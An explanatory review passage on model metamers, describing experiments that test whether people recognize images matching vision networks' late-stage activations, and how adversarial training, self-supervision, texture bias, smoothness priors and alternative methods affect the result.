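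In an experiment with 21 participants, the group tested three self-supervised networks built on ResNet50 (SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL) and a ResNet50 trained with labels. In a separate experiment with 23 participants, they compared a fourth self-supervised method, IPCL, with a supervised network of the same design, a modified AlexNet. Both of these networks trained on images altered in the same ways, so they differed mainly in whether they had labels.

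People's recognition of the metamers also fell toward chance for the self-supervised networks. At intermediate stages, people recognized metamers from some of these networks more often than those from their supervised counterparts, with the largest gain for MoCo v2. The size of the difference depended on the stage, and this dependence accounted for 44 percent of the relevant variance in the ResNet50 comparison but only 12 percent in the IPCL comparison. Even the better scores were low, and the metamers looked little like the photographs they matched.

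Recognition of metamers from the ResNet50 versions had already declined before the last stage, a classifier that the group had added and trained on ImageNet labels. A failure at that stage alone could have been due to labels, but the earlier stages had learned without them.

Feather and colleagues find the result particularly striking because self-supervised training is designed to produce invariance. It teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, such as cropping, but the network evidently still ignores many others that people notice. The decline in recognition was much the same with and without labels, so they suggest that the cause may be something the two kinds of network share.

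### Texture bias

Another well-known difference is that networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. If a network identifies a bear mostly by its fur, an image with patches of fur scattered in the wrong places could produce much the same activations in its late layers as a photograph of a bear. A person looking for the outline of an animal wouldn't see one.

If this were the main cause, networks that relied more on shape should have more recognizable metamers. Stylized ImageNet, a training set that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, can be used to test this. A computer repainted each photograph in the set in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The bear keeps its outline but may have the brushwork of a landscape in place of fur, so its texture no longer indicates its class. Networks trained on these images rely more on shape.

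Feather and colleagues showed 21 participants metamers from a ResNet50 and an AlexNet trained on Stylized ImageNet, along with metamers from the standard versions. People found the two sets about equally hard to recognize. The way recognition changed across stages did not differ significantly between the standard and Stylized ImageNet versions (P = 0.979 for ResNet50 and P = 0.487 for AlexNet). The estimated effects were also small, at about 1 and 5 percent of the relevant variance, which matters because an experiment that is too small can also produce a large P value.

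Reducing the networks' bias toward texture over shape in this way did not make their metamers more recognizable, so the invariances that make metamers unrecognizable must include much more than that bias.

### Poor matches

The remaining possible explanation was that late stages are harder to match, and that people failed to recognize their metamers because the search had stopped too far from the reference. If so, the metamers with the closest matches should have been easier to recognize than the rest.

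Most of the matches were very close, and where their quality varied, it did not predict how well people recognized the metamers. Poor matches therefore do not explain the poor recognition. Recognition also stayed poor with a different optimization method, although the change had some effect on what the metamers looked like.

### HMAX, a model designed by hand

All the networks so far learned their filters from huge sets of images. The designers of HMAX instead drew on what was known about simple and complex cells in the visual cortex, and their model is much shallower. One might expect it to have more human-like invariances, even though it recognizes objects less accurately.

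HMAX alternates between matching patterns and keeping the strongest matches. Its first stage, S1, responds to edges and bars of various orientations and sizes. The second, C1, keeps only the strongest response among neighboring positions and sizes, so a small shift of an edge barely changes its output. S2 compares the resulting pattern with a set of small patches taken from natural images, and C2 keeps the best match for each patch, wherever it occurs in the image.

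The last step discards a lot of information, because the C2 activations record how well each patch matched at its best position but not where that position was. An image with equally good matches in a jumbled arrangement would produce the same activations.

The search had to be modified for HMAX. For the first 2,000 of every 3,000 steps, the program matched only a random subset of the units, and it chose a new subset every 50 steps. Even unrelated photographs produced strongly correlated activations in the model's later stages, so correlations couldn't be used to check those stages, and the group relied on the signal-to-noise ratio alone.

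Twenty participants saw 200 images, with about 33 trials per condition, so individual scores were steadier than in the first experiment. People recognized metamers from the early stages of HMAX but not those from its C2 stage. Feather and colleagues judged the C2 metamers to be about as unrecognizable as late-stage metamers from the deep networks. The comparison is rough because the HMAX metamers were in black and white and the others were in color.

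The failure therefore does not depend on learning from millions of images or on having dozens of layers. A model can fail just by discarding the wrong information, and HMAX discards a lot of it in a single pooling step that ignores position. The deep networks may fail for a different reason.

Feather and colleagues suggest one possible reason why such different models share the problem. Biological systems may represent information about an object's pose or position separately from its identity, rather than discarding it. A later process could then recognize a bear regardless of its pose, while the pose remains available. Training a network for a single goal does little to encourage this separation, but training it on several tasks at once might. None of these experiments tested that idea.

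### Which models people have been tested on

The 2023 recognition experiments with images cover convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a few networks trained on larger datasets, four self-supervised networks, two trained on Stylized ImageNet, and HMAX. They also include networks with adversarial training or a modified architecture, whose metamers were in some cases much easier to recognize. The results may not apply to later image encoders.

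More recent work with human observers has mostly addressed different questions. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) introduces MetamerGen, a system that generates scenes from the features of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. It combines detailed features from the places a viewer looked at with degraded features from the rest of the scene. People then judged whether the generated image was the same as the original. A "same" answer suggests that the image contains what the viewer had taken in from the scene. This experiment does not show whether people would recognize an image that began as noise and matched DINOv2's activations at a late stage, because MetamerGen has to fill in whatever the features do not specify.

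In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) varied images along the features of a convolutional network and used people's responses to find how far an image could change before observers noticed. This maps human metamers directly, but it tests whether people can tell two images apart, which is stricter than testing whether they can still name the object.

Ono and colleagues used a far wider range of networks, 80 classifiers from 15 architecture families. But their images matched predicted brain responses, not the classifiers' activations, so even if people recognized every image, this would not show that they could recognize the classifiers' metamers.

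Different families of networks may also behave differently. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers that match several networks at once. By its measures, late-layer metamers became recognizable when the networks were convolutional but not when they were transformers. Only a few of the models in the 2023 experiments were transformers, so the human evidence is most limited for the architecture that many newer image encoders use.

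## What adversarial training changes

More data, training without labels and training on stylized pictures all left late-stage metamers close to unrecognizable, but adversarial training made a large difference. Researchers developed it to stop tiny changes to an image from altering a network's decision, so it was not obvious that it would help with metamers.

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore. But networks fail the metamer test because they already ignore changes that people notice. Adversarial training could add the human invariances a network lacked without removing the ones people don't share, so Feather and colleagues did not know what to expect.

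### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss small. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is for an image with a known label, and it is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss within a fixed distance of that image:

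min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation with norm at most ε. E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum describes an attack on the network, and the outer minimum describes training the network to withstand it. If the loss is small even for the worst perturbation of an image, no perturbation within the limit can change the network's decision about that image.

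Suppose the next training image is a photograph of a bear. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds ε, the program replaces the image with the nearest one within that limit. After repeating these steps several times, it gives the network the altered image with the label "bear" and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It attacks the next image using the updated network, so the perturbations change as the network learns.

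Like the metamer search, the attack changes an image while the weights stay fixed. But the metamer search changes the image to match a list of activations, with no limit on how far the result can be from the starting image.

A gradient search might miss the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that a network trained against this attack will also resist other gradient-based attacks, although they cannot rule out rare perturbations that are much worse. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks still classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits and 46 percent of small color photographs correctly.

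### Inverting robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gave the first sign that adversarial training might affect metamers. It compared a standard ResNet50 with one trained adversarially under an L2 limit of 3. Most of the tests used Restricted ImageNet, which groups related ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Perturbations of that size cut accuracy from 98.0 to 4.7 percent in the standard network and from 92.4 to 81.9 percent in the adversarially trained one.

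Each test started with a source image and a target image. Gradient descent changed the source until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer were close to the target's. The method used no smoothness penalty or other assumption about what natural images look like. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the source, but with the robust network it took on the target's main visible features without copying it exactly.

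The robust network gave similar results from different source photographs and from random noise, including when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data or was an artificial pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues essentially applied the metamer search to one late stage of the network, but they did not measure whether people could recognize the results. They showed examples beside the targets, which makes a resemblance easy to see. Someone who had never seen the target might not be able to name the object.

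### Human recognition of metamers from robust networks

Feather and colleagues ran that test in two experiments, one with versions of ResNet50 and the other with versions of AlexNet. Each experiment had 20 participants, who did the same 16-way task as before. The table lists each network and the share of ImageNet photographs it classified correctly among 1,000 classes.

| Training | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
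|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial, L2, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 41.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 4/255 | 62.4% | not tested |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 47.9% | 29.7% |
| Random, L2, ε = 3 | 76.6% | 58.0% |
| Random, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 73.1% | 57.7% |

The networks trained on random perturbations are controls. Adversarial training uses altered photographs instead of clean ones, and this alone might have made the metamers more recognizable. The L2 controls were therefore trained on photographs with random perturbations within the same limit. For the L∞ controls, each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8/255. Each photograph received a new perturbation every time it was used in training.

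Random perturbations have much less effect on a network than adversarial ones of equal size. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in an image, with weights that are equal in size but mixed in sign. An adversarial perturbation moves every value in the direction that lowers the score, so all the effects add up. A random perturbation moves about half the values in the direction that raises the score, so most of the effects cancel. Its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. Training on random perturbations therefore does little to prepare a network for adversarial ones.

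People recognized metamers from each of the five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than metamers from the standard version of the same network (P < 0.0001 in each case). The type of training accounted for more than 85 percent of the relevant variance in every comparison. Four further comparisons used control networks trained with random perturbations of the same kind and size as the adversarial ones. In all four, people recognized metamers from the adversarially trained network significantly more often.

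The AlexNet comparison is cleaner than the ResNet50 one because the group trained the robust AlexNet networks and their controls with the same settings. The group took its robust ResNet50 networks pretrained from the robustness library, so they may have differed from their controls in ways other than adversarial training. But both architectures gave the same result.

The robust networks classified ordinary photographs less accurately than the standard ones, so higher accuracy cannot explain why their metamers were more recognizable. Lower accuracy does not explain it either. The standard AlexNet (56.5 percent) is almost as accurate as the ResNet50 trained under the L2 limit (57.9 percent), yet people recognized almost none of the standard AlexNet's late-stage metamers.

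Most of the benefit appeared at late stages, because people could already recognize early-stage metamers from standard networks. Feather and colleagues compared an AlexNet trained on adversarial L2 perturbations with a control AlexNet trained on random perturbations. People recognized metamers from the last of the adversarially trained network's eight stages about as often as those from the control's third stage. They recognized metamers from the control's last stage no more often than chance.

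People still recognized metamers from the late stages of every robust network less often than natural photographs, and many of these metamers remained unrecognizable. Averaging over a stage also hides differences between images. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers collected more answers per image to see whether different people recognized the same ones. As examples, they chose metamers that everyone had named correctly and others that nobody had, using only images with at least eight answers.

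Adversarial training also helped with most of the speech networks, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to these two image networks. Smoother pictures don't seem to fully explain the benefit either, since adding a smoothness penalty to the search for a standard network's metamers helped less than adversarial training did.

### How a 16-way choice flatters distorted images

The scores for robust networks probably overstate how much people recognized, because even a badly distorted image can help them narrow down the options. For example, people who can tell only whether a metamer shows an animal, a vehicle or an everyday object can still rule out some of the options.

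Someone who always identifies the right group and guesses within it will be correct on one in five animals, one in five vehicles and one in six objects. Since each category has the same number of images, the overall score is 3/16, or about 19 percent. That is three times chance, even though the person has not recognized anything more specific than the group. If a vague four-legged shape narrows the choice to bear, cat, dog and elephant, the score for those images rises to 25 percent.

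The list of answer choices matters more for robust networks than for standard ones, whose late-stage metamers mostly looked like noise and gave people few clues. People did the same task for both kinds of network, so the comparison still shows that metamers from robust networks contain more information people can use. But some of the gain may come from people narrowing down the options rather than recognizing the object. If people had to name the object without a list, the shortfall at late stages would probably be larger.

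### A possible mechanism

In an MIT News article about the study, Feather says of adversarial training, "we don't really know why it has that effect". One possible explanation, based on a mathematical argument rather than an experiment, is that the search has to change the starting noise much more when the network is robust.

Let f(x) be the activations of a stage for image x. Suppose the activations never change by more than L times the change in the image:

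‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all images x and y

The smallest L for which this holds is the stage's Lipschitz constant. A stage with a large constant is very sensitive to at least some small changes. Now let n be the starting noise, r the reference and m a perfect metamer, so that f(m) = f(r). Let D be the distance between the activations for the noise and those for the reference. Then

D = ‖f(n) − f(m)‖ ≤ L‖n − m‖, so ‖n − m‖ ≥ D/L

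The search must therefore change the noise by at least D/L. If D = 10 and L = 100, a change of only 0.1 may be enough. Spread evenly over the image, this would alter each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so a person would see the same noise. If D = 10 and L = 2, the change must be at least 5, which is 50 times as large.

Even a change of 5 is small for an image of this size, about three brightness levels per value if spread evenly. A typical photograph is roughly 90 away from the starting noise, judging by the average and spread of ImageNet's pixel values. The example shows how sensitivity affects the minimum change, but not how noise could become a picture of a bear.

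Adversarial training plausibly reduces this sensitivity because it penalizes a network whenever a small change to the image greatly increases the loss. Training on random perturbations should reduce it much less, which fits the results for the controls. But adversarial training acts directly only on changes near the training photographs that affect the network's decision, so it does not guarantee a small L at every stage or around the noise where the search begins.

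The ratio D/L matters, so a small L is also not enough by itself. For example, halving all the activations at a stage and doubling the weights that follow halves both L and D, but leaves the network's decisions and the minimum change the same.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated their matching procedure with a limit on how far the search could move from the source photograph, and recorded how close it came to the target's activations. They divided the remaining distance by the size of the target's activations, so rescaling a stage would not affect the result. With the standard network, the search came close to the target's activations without moving far from the source, but with the robust network it could not get a close match until the limit was far larger than the perturbations used in training.

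The robust network required much larger changes at the second-to-last layer. The experiment tested only that layer and started from photographs, so it is weaker evidence about searches that start from noise or match other stages.

Engstrom and colleagues go further and suggest that in a robust network, two images may need to look alike in content to produce similar activations. The inequality does not support that conclusion, because it concerns only the size of a change, not whether the change means anything to people. For example, a stage's only output might be the average of all the values in the image. If the noise has an average of 0.5 and the reference an average of 0.8, the search has to raise the values by 0.3 on average. The smallest change that does this just makes the noise brighter, even though its norm is 0.3 × 388, or about 116, which is more than the distance from the noise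 to a typical photograph.

Something else must therefore explain why the changes tend to produce recognizable objects. Engstrom and colleagues propose that when a network has to ignore perturbations that people ignore, it tends to rely on features closer to the ones people use. That is plausible, but their pictures do not show which features people use. Sensitivity is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the robustness of adversarially trained networks poorly predicted how recognizable their metamers were.

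### Robust networks and peripheral vision

The distortions that remain in images from robust networks may resemble the information people lose in peripheral vision. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) tested this with 12 MIT undergraduates, using images generated from a standard and a robust ResNet50 trained on Restricted ImageNet. The researchers made two images for each photograph by starting from different noise and matching the photograph's activations in the second-to-last layer.

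For comparison, Harrington and Deza used texforms, which come from Freeman and Simoncelli's model of peripheral vision. A texform keeps the coarse layout of a photograph but scrambles its local texture. They chose the model's settings so that texforms were about as distorted as the robust network's images, according to an automatic measure of image similarity.

Participants kept their eyes on the center of the screen and did two tasks:

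- In the oddity task, three images appeared one after another away from the center of gaze, each for 100 milliseconds, and participants picked the odd one out. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.
- In the matching task, an image appeared at the center for 100 milliseconds. After a one-second mask, two images appeared to the left and right for 100 milliseconds, and participants chose the one that matched. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

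Participants always did the oddity task first, so that they had not yet looked directly at any of the images. In some trials they had to tell a generated image from the original photograph, and in others they compared two generated images of the same photograph. Each participant completed 72 oddity trials and 80 matching trials for every combination of image type, comparison and distance from the center of gaze.

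Participants could tell the standard network's images from the original photographs almost perfectly at every distance from the center of gaze. They could hardly tell two of the network's images apart, much as two samples of noise look alike. For the robust network, performance on both comparisons fell as the images moved outward. Slightly beyond 30 degrees, participants could barely tell the robust network's images from the originals. Performance with texforms fell in a similar way.

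Harrington and Deza conclude that the robust network captures aspects of peripheral vision that the standard network misses. The similar curves are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the researchers tuned the texforms to be as distorted as the robust images. Many kinds of moderate distortion would also be harder to see farther from the center of gaze. The standard network's images don't rule out this explanation, because they were so unlike photographs that people could spot them at any distance. A better control would be images as distorted as the robust ones, but in a way unrelated to texture.

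They also report that the robust network classified texforms correctly almost twice as often as the standard network did. This suggests that the robust network relies more on information that texforms preserve, but does not show that the network processes images as peripheral vision does. The human experiments also do not show whether people could name the objects, because participants only judged which images were the same or different.

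Harrington and Deza conjecture that peripheral vision helps protect people from adversarial perturbations. As people move their eyes, they see the same object both clearly and in a scrambled, texture-like form, and learning to treat the two as the same might make recognition more robust. Researchers could test this by training a network on texforms, which are images scrambled in a similar way, and then attacking it, but generating the hundreds of thousands of images required could take months.

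## How far the result depends on the generation method

The search for a metamer starts from noise, and late-stage metamers from standard networks look like noise, so people might fail to recognize them more because of the search than because of the network. Changing the optimizer has little effect, much less than changing the quantity it minimizes. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, late-layer metamers of single networks are still unrecognizable when generated with projected gradient descent, a method borrowed from work on adversarial attacks.

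### Smoothness penalties

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties to the mismatch, each with a weight that sets its strength. Both apply to the image x after subtracting an average. The α-norm term is

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α

with α = 6. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its contribution by 64, so the term hardly affects ordinary values but keeps extreme ones in check.

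The other penalty, total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbors to the right and below:

R_TV(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^(β/2)

Here i is the pixel's row and j its column. A flat patch adds nothing to the penalty, while static adds a lot. The exponent β determines how much the penalty for a sharp edge differs from the penalty for a gradual change. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row. With β = 1, the total is 1 whether the rise takes a single step or ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the single step still adds 1, but the ten small steps add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

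They added the penalties because a network trained to classify images may discard much of the low-level structure that makes an image look natural, and a penalty can partly restore it. When they made the penalty much weaker, the activations still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". They had seen the effect behind the metamer results years earlier, but did not measure whether people could recognize the images.

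Feather and colleagues tested the same two penalties, with α = 6 and β = 2, on a standard AlexNet. Twenty people saw the resulting metamers, along with ordinary metamers from the same network and metamers from an adversarially trained one. To give the penalties a good chance of helping, the group tried several strengths of the α-norm term on a few examples and kept the one that seemed to make the images most recognizable. They smoothed metamers from late stages up to 100 times as strongly as those from early stages. Because some images came out too gray, they also added a condition in which the search began with steps 16 times as large.

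With either step size, people recognized metamers made with the penalties significantly more often than ordinary ones, but still significantly less often than metamers from the adversarially trained network and far less often than photographs.

The penalized metamers also tended to match the reference's activations less closely, because the penalty can weaken edges that the network responds to. For example, suppose a stage's only output is the difference d between two neighboring pixels, which is 0.6 in the reference. The penalized search minimizes (d − 0.6)² + λd², where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at d = 0.6/(1 + λ), so with λ = 0.5 the search ends at 0.4 instead of 0.6.

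This conflict is worst at early stages, which respond to fine detail. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage passed the matching checks. Mahendran and Vedaldi had found the same pattern in a similar network. They measured the error as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs. Making the smoothing 100 times as strong raised the average error from 10 to 41 percent at the first layer, but only from 5.3 to 8.5 percent at the last. The last layer evidently responds very little to the noise that smoothing removes.

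### Why a prior defeats the purpose of the test

Smoothness penalties are a simple kind of prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. An image generated with such a penalty is still a metamer if the network responds to it almost as it does to the reference. But if people recognize the image, the reason may be the penalty rather than the network.

If the prior were so strong that the search could return only photographs, any image that the network classified as a bear would usually show a bear, because the network classifies photographs well. The network would then pass the metamer test through its ordinary accuracy, however many noise images it also classified as bears. The same problem is known in research on visualizing networks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) arranges visualization methods on a spectrum from no constraint to searching through real photographs. It warns that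 with priors learned from data, which give the most realistic pictures, it can be hard to tell the model's contribution from the prior's.

This is why Feather and colleagues left priors out of the standard search. They also note that it isn't obvious what prior to use for sound.

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) argues that because people apply these networks to natural images, a network's behavior on other images is of comparatively little interest. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn what a network responds to in ordinary photographs. It is less convincing for a model of human vision, which should also account for what people see in static, drawings and computer-generated patterns. Some applications also take a network beyond natural inputs. For example, Feather and colleagues expect invariances that people lack to cause trouble in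 signal enhancement, where a model is used to clean up a signal.

Priors also help show what information a network has kept. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) inverts AlexNet's layers by requiring the reconstructed image to be the output of an untrained convolutional network. For AlexNet's late, fully connected layers, this method often gave interpretable images, whereas a total variation prior still gave noisy ones. The untrained network has no information about particular objects, so if a bear appears in the reconstruction, its form must come from AlexNet's activations. A late stage can therefore retain enough information to reconstruct a recognizable object and still respond in the same way to images that nobody can recognize.

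### The same networks with three different losses

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argue that the choice of loss explains why earlier researchers reached conflicting conclusions about late layers. They call their images "identically represented inputs", which are model metamers under another name. Most come from a network's second-to-last layer. The search starts from random pixels and minimizes

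‖g(x) − g(t)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λR(x)

where g gives the layer's activations, t is the reference and R is an added term. They compared three versions:

- With no added term, R is zero, as in the standard metamer search.
- A "human-leaning" version steers the search toward images that look meaningful. The group tried smoothness penalties and other methods, but reported results for the one that gave the best-looking images, which requires the match to survive small rotations and changes of scale and color.
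- An "adversarial" version rewards images for looking different from the reference. It measures the difference with LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity that uses the early layers of a trained network.

People judged only the images made with no added term. In one survey, crowdworkers saw a generated image and chose whether it looked more like the reference or the starting noise. They chose the reference 93 to 99.5 percent of the time for three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but only 0 to 5 percent of the time for the standard versions. In another survey, crowdworkers matched each generated image to one of three possible references. They were right 92 to 99 percent of the time for the adversarially trained networks and 33 to 38 percent for the standard ones, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

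These results agree with the recognition experiments, but the task is much easier than naming an object. A brown blur on a green background looks more like a photograph of a bear in a meadow than like static, even if nobody could tell it was a bear. So a score of 99.5 percent doesn't conflict with the finding that many late-stage metamers from robust networks remain unrecognizable.

Nanda and colleagues compared the three losses using LPIPS instead of crowdworkers. The table shows how often LPIPS rated the generated image as closer to the reference than to the starting noise. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

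| Training data and network | No added term | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet50 | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet50 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, standard VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, robust VGG16 | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet18 | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet18 | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard VGG16 | 0% | 21.9% | 0% |
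| CIFAR-10, robust VGG16 | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

Most of the standard networks seem to share some invariances with people when the human-leaning loss is used, but hardly any network does with the adversarial loss, even among the robust ones. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the human-leaning loss overstates agreement with people and that the adversarial loss makes nearly all networks look equally bad. They recommend leaving out any added term when comparing networks.

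The adversarial column needs some caution because LPIPS was both the measure the search worked against and the one used to score the result, and a search can exploit flaws in such a measure. The examples in the paper look nothing like their references, but the crowdworkers never rated these images. LPIPS is also a rough substitute for human judgments. It gave the robust ImageNet ResNet50 54 percent where people gave it 99.5 percent, and it ranked the robust VGG16 above that network, while people ranked it below. LPIPS separates robust networks from standard ones, but small differences between robust networks mean little.

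Another of their tests, which used random noise as the reference instead of a photograph, shows how a prior can impose its own content. With no added term, people could still often match the images generated from robust networks to the right noise pattern. The human-leaning search failed to reproduce the noise because it suppresses fine detail, even when the reference consists of it.

### Which training choices helped

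When they generated images with no added term, Nanda and colleagues found the best agreement in networks that combined residual connections, adversarial training under an L2 limit and self-supervised training with SimCLR. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding adversarial perturbations to SimCLR's usual alterations of each photograph gave the highest scores in early and middle training, above those of the best supervised network. Standard supervised networks trained without adversarial perturbations scored at or near zero, even with strong alterations.

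Ordinary alterations such as flips, rotations and color changes helped some adversarially trained networks. They raised the score of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 76.5 percent but made no real difference to a DenseNet121, which scored about 94 percent with or without them.

The evidence about architecture is less consistent across datasets. On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG16 scored almost zero although it was about as accurate as the robust ResNet18. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the robust networks scored well whatever their architecture. However, a ResNet50 trained with a faster form of adversarial training, under an L∞ limit of 4/255, scored 0 percent on ImageNet, although Feather and colleagues had found that adversarial training under the same limit made a ResNet50's metamers clearly more recognizable to people. The faster training may have been less effective,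 or LPIPS may have failed to detect a resemblance that people would notice.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that explores a network's invariances without using gradients. It starts with a reference image and one unit, usually the unit in the last stage that gives the score for a class such as "cup". It then searches for images that keep the unit's activation close to its original value (the squeeze) while making either the activations at an earlier stage or the pixels themselves as different as possible from the reference's (the stretch).

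A pretrained generator produces each image from a list of 4,096 numbers. In each round, the program tries 50 lists, ranks the resulting images by both goals, and uses the best 30 percent to choose the lists for the next round. It runs for up to 500 rounds. The program needs only the activations, so researchers could in principle use the method on recorded neurons, for which they have no gradients.

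The constraint is fairly loose. In one experiment, stretching the pixels of images that strongly activated their units reduced activation by an average of 34 percent. Most of the method's images still activated their unit about as strongly as the top 0.1 percent of photographs did.

The results depend on where the stretch applies. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle stage changed texture and color, and stretching a late stage changed the viewpoint or added more objects. Twenty-five people classified images made from photographs in 12 categories. They recognized images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than those from a standard one. They recognized the adversarially trained network's images best when the stretch applied to the pixels and worst when it applied to a late stage, whereas they recognized the standard network's images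 best when it applied to a late stage.

This looks like the reverse of the metamer results, so Tausani and colleagues compared the methods directly. They generated metamers of the same 120 photographs with the code from Feather and colleagues. Six other network architectures, each in a standard and a robust version, then classified the metamers. Each pair of accuracies in the table shows the average for the standard versions, then for the robust ones. Chance accuracy is 8.3 percent. Each distance is measured from the reference at the stage named and divided by the average distance between two photographs of the same class at that stage.

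| Network and stage | Accuracy, metamers | Accuracy, Stretch-and-Squeeze | Distance, metamers | Distance, Stretch-and-Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99.9% / 98.9% | 39.7% / 22.4% | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| Standard, middle | 93.9% / 88.3% | 47.6% / 25.6% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Standard, late | 31.0% / 12.1% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 0.93 | 2.23 |
| Robust, pixels | 99.8% / 98.9% | 84.3% / 93.6% | 0.01 | 1.98 |
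| Robust, middle | 99.7% / 98.5% | 72.2% / 85.7% | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Robust, late | 99.4% / 99.0% | 72.1% / 88.8% | 0.03 | 1.70 |

At the standard network's late stage, the judges recognized far more of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images than of the metamers, even though the Stretch-and-Squeeze images were more than twice as far from the reference.

For the robust network, metamers lie far closer to their references than two photographs of the same class lie to each other. Tausani and colleagues say this of metamers in general, but at the standard network's late stage the ratio of the two distances is 0.93. Those metamers apparently matched their references poorly, so the low accuracies of 31 and 12 percent may partly reflect unsuccessful searches. This problem does not apply to the human experiments, because Feather and colleagues discarded poor matches.

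### One unit or a whole stage

A metamer reproduces the activation of every unit at a stage, so every later activation and class score also stays the same. Stretch-and-Squeeze is a different test because it preserves only one unit's response. An image can keep a high "cup" score while the other 999 scores change, and one of them may even exceed the "cup" score.

In the earlier example, the stage has two activations, x₁ + x₂ and x₃, and the reference is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). The input (0.5, 0.5, 0) preserves the first activation, since both sums are 1, but changes the second from 0.5 to 0. It would count as invariant for the first unit, but it is not a metamer because the stage's full set of activations differs from that of the reference.

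If people cannot recognize a metamer, the whole stage does not register a difference that matters to them, whereas an unrecognizable Stretch-and-Squeeze image shows this only for the chosen unit. Other units may respond to the difference, and those at the stretched stage must, because the method selects images that change their responses.

The two trends can both be correct because "late" means opposite things in the two methods. A late-stage metamer has to match the reference at a late stage but can differ before it. An image stretched at a late stage has to differ there, so changes that the network ignores by that point, such as static, don't affect its ranking.

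Another important difference is that Stretch-and-Squeeze uses a generator trained on natural images. Tausani and colleagues suspect that this generator strongly steers the search toward natural-looking results. Their images from the standard network lacked the fine patterns that usually appear when researchers optimize images for such networks. The generator acts as the kind of prior that Feather and colleagues deliberately left out, so the more recognizable late-stage images from Stretch-and-Squeeze are not evidence against the metamer result.

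### What uneven sampling can and cannot explain

None of these methods samples a network's metamers evenly, so nobody knows what share of all the metamers of a bear photograph people would recognize. Even so, each unrecognizable metamer is evidence against the network as a model of human perception. A better search method can also find recognizable metamers, but the unrecognizable ones still exist. They are also easy to find. The standard search produces them for most references at late stages of standard networks, even though it has no term that rewards strange-looking images.

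Rankings of networks are more sensitive to the generation method, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, and results from Nanda and colleagues show how large the effect can be. On CIFAR-10, the robust ResNet18 led the robust VGG16 by 63 percentage points with no added term and by 38 with the human-leaning term. With the adversarial term, both networks scored close to zero. If LPIPS is accurate for those images, even robust networks have many metamers that look nothing like the reference, and the standard search seldom finds them.

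The advantage of adversarially trained networks over standard ones is better supported than most rankings of networks. In the AlexNet experiment, only the standard network's metamers benefited from smoothing, yet people still recognized them less often than the robust network's. The advantage also appears with the human-leaning loss and in people's judgments of Stretch-and-Squeeze images. Smaller differences, such as those between two kinds of adversarial training, have not been tested under such changes of method.

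## Metamers of speech and sound networks

The MIT group ran the same test on networks that recognize spoken words and got much the same outcome as for images. Unlike the image networks, the sound networks have a fixed model of the ear before the trained layers, so the group could apply adversarial training in two places and compare the results.

### From waveform to cochleagram

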